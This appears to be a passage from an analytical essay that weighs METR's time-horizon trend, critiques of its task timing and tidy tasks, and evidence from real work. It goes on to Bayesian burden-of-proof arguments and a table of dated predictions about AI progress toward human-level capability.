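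The usual defence is that overestimated human times change the level of the graph but not its trend. If every human time were 18 times too long, models would be 4.2 doublings behind where they seem to be, a delay of 15 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Witkin answers that the error may grow with task length, since expertise may save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one. Suppose the one-hour tasks really take an hour, but an expert would finish the "16-hour" tasks in four. A model that progressed from the one-hour tasks to the "16-hour" tasks would appear to have doubled its horizon four times but would really have doubled it only twice, so the true doubling time would be twice the published one. He is also right that METR's error bars did not cover uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans.

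Later work has tested part of this. In November ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were evidently harder than the times from successful attempts suggested. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more able people, which could change the doubling time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also reports that the trend hardly changed without the tasks whose human times were estimates.

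The graph should leave someone's view unchanged only if it would be equally likely whether or not AI had become much better at long tasks, which is hard to believe. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Leaked answers and slow timings could account for part of that, so they are good reasons to change one's view less than the graph alone would justify.

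Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, replied to Bouchard that other organisations had found a doubling time of about four months on very different tasks. Bouchard asked how a study that applied METR's method could answer criticisms of that method. Jacobine answered that it used different tasks and different people. That addresses the complaints about METR's contacts and HCAST's leaked answers, but not the complaint about tidy tasks if the new tasks are tidy too. Bouchard noted that one of the replications used only tasks whose instructions contained all the necessary information.

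### From tidy tasks to real work

The more important question is how far the trend extends to untidy work, and the evidence from November 2026 is mixed. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers included tasks that require judgement. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although the best models' designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

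In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that, for the same models, METR's trend implies an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

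Naam's ratios depend on horizons that he and others inferred from a general index of AI ability, so they do not compare two direct measurements. Employees also sometimes ask for things that no one could do, as he discusses. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore. Slow growth inside the companies is a bigger problem for believers than a low level, which delays AGI by a few doublings, because slow growth would mean that the doublings are not happening where they matter.

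### Extrapolation and explanation

Bouchard's deeper objection, which would apply even to a perfect graph, is that extending a trend with no causal explanation of why it will continue "is not empiricism! It is mysticism!" Her example is a joke graph from *The Economist* that predicts when shops will sell a razor with 14 blades. She also quotes a talk in which Deutsch, the physicist whose principle believers rely on, warned that theories without explanations hold back progress even more than untestable ones.

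A forecast that can fail on a stated date is an empirical claim, so "mysticism" is the wrong word for it. People predicted eclipses from old records long before anyone knew what caused them, and their predictions were empirical. But they had seen the same cycle repeat many times, whereas exponential growth in the real world always ends at some point, and a graph of the growth so far does not show when. Bouchard is right that a forecaster needs a reason to think the trend will last long enough for the forecast to come true.

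The best example is Anthropic's annual revenue, which rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in early 2026, a factor of 300. Bouchard calculates that two more such rises would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times the world's present output. She adds that revenue would also grow fast if AI were a useful tool that was not leading to AGI, or if investors had inflated a bubble. One commenter replied that he was not extending the curve forever, but expected revenue to reach a level that tools of limited use could not explain, perhaps several trillion dollars a year. This is a better argument, because higher revenue more strongly favours human-level AI over the other explanations. Many products could earn $30 billion, but very few could earn as much as a large part of the world's office work.

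Believers have also offered causal explanations for METR's trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the trend's recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase their spending on it very fast while it was a small part of their computing budget, but they can't once it is a large part, so the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

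By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, and that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She relies on METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

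These are the kind of explanations Bouchard asked for, and they make belief easier to test because they predict different things. If horizons are still growing tenfold a year at the end of 2027, the first explanation would be hard to defend, while a clear slowdown would count against the second.

### Who has the burden of proof

In court, the burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is inconclusive, because the judge has to reach a verdict. A forecaster doesn't have to reach one and can give a probability, such as 30%. People who argue about the burden of proof for AGI are really arguing about what probability a reasonable person should start with.

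Doubters often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The arithmetic supports them, since raising a claim's probability from 1% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. But it doesn't determine which claims are extraordinary. AGI by 2030 looks extraordinary beside the history of technology, because no earlier invention could do almost all of people's mental work. A sudden halt looks strange too, to someone who has watched seven years of doublings. The claim that no machine will ever reach human level is also very bold, because it covers every machine anyone will ever build.

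Schubert assumes by default that the trend will continue. This works well for short periods, but trends conflict. World output has grown by 3% or 4% a year for decades, and it cannot continue at that rate while Anthropic's revenue multiplies by 300 every three years. Someone who takes the economic trend as the default will expect AI to slow down, while taking the AI trend as the default means expecting the economy to grow much faster. Choosing between them requires a causal argument, which the appeal to a default was supposed to avoid.

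Starting at 50% because one knows nothing is no more neutral than starting at another number. A person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and for the same reason a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, implies that it has no chance of arriving in the 2030s.

Neither side has a privileged starting point, but both can still respond to evidence. Suppose a doubter gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032, and a believer gives 60%. They agree on a test for the end of 2027, a month-long office project with the usual amount of confusion. Both think AI has an 80% chance of passing if it will be able to do most office work by 2032, and a 20% chance if it won't.

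| | Before the test | AI passes | AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| Believer | 60% | 86% | 27% |

The doubter and the believer still disagree after either result, although both have changed their odds by a factor of four. Three independent passes would raise the doubter's probability to 88%, and three failures would lower the believer's to about 2%.

A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI is more like the judge, since doing nothing is also a decision. It may reasonably prepare for something it thinks unlikely if being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing needlessly. That judgement is about the relative harms and is not a reason to think AGI more probable.

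### Dated predictions by believers

Believers in human-level AI have made testable predictions, and some have been wrong. A commenter in tdo's thread read the curve in *AI 2027* as implying an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores reaching 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* concerns a forecast that was too low. Its median for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and its 80th percentile was 40 hours. The forecaster withdrew it within months for that reason, and the latest figure is about 40 hours.

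Several predictions are still open.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, from about 40 hours in November 2026 to 400 a year later | A figure near 130 hours, the result of doubling every seven months |
| Growth slows by the end of 2027 as spending on reinforcement learning levels off | Tenfold growth throughout 2027 |
| AI's contribution to AI research compounds, giving superintelligence by about November 2027 | No superintelligence by then, or AI research slowing to its earlier pace |
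| Anthropic's revenue trend continues, passing $200 billion a year by June 2027 | Lower revenue |

The revenue prediction is Bouchard's calculation of what extrapolation implies, and she offered to bet $20 against it. Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive, so its failure would be stronger evidence against compounding than against AGI. The prediction about horizons is hard to test because it needs tasks lasting hundreds of hours that people have completed. METR (2026) estimates that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. If the trend continues beyond the longest tasks available for testing, believers will be unable to show that they were right, and they should not count the lack of a measured slowdown as a success.

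METR's judgement tasks may therefore be a better test than longer programming jobs. If progress on checkable work carries over to other work, models should soon be designing tests of AI that METR's staff want to use. Suppose that by the end of 2027 models can do programming jobs ten times as long as today's, but their test designs are still borderline and time horizons inside OpenAI and Google have barely grown. Believers who expected progress to carry over should then become much less confident that AGI is near. They could keep some of that confidence if they proposed a reason for the delay and a date by which it should end.
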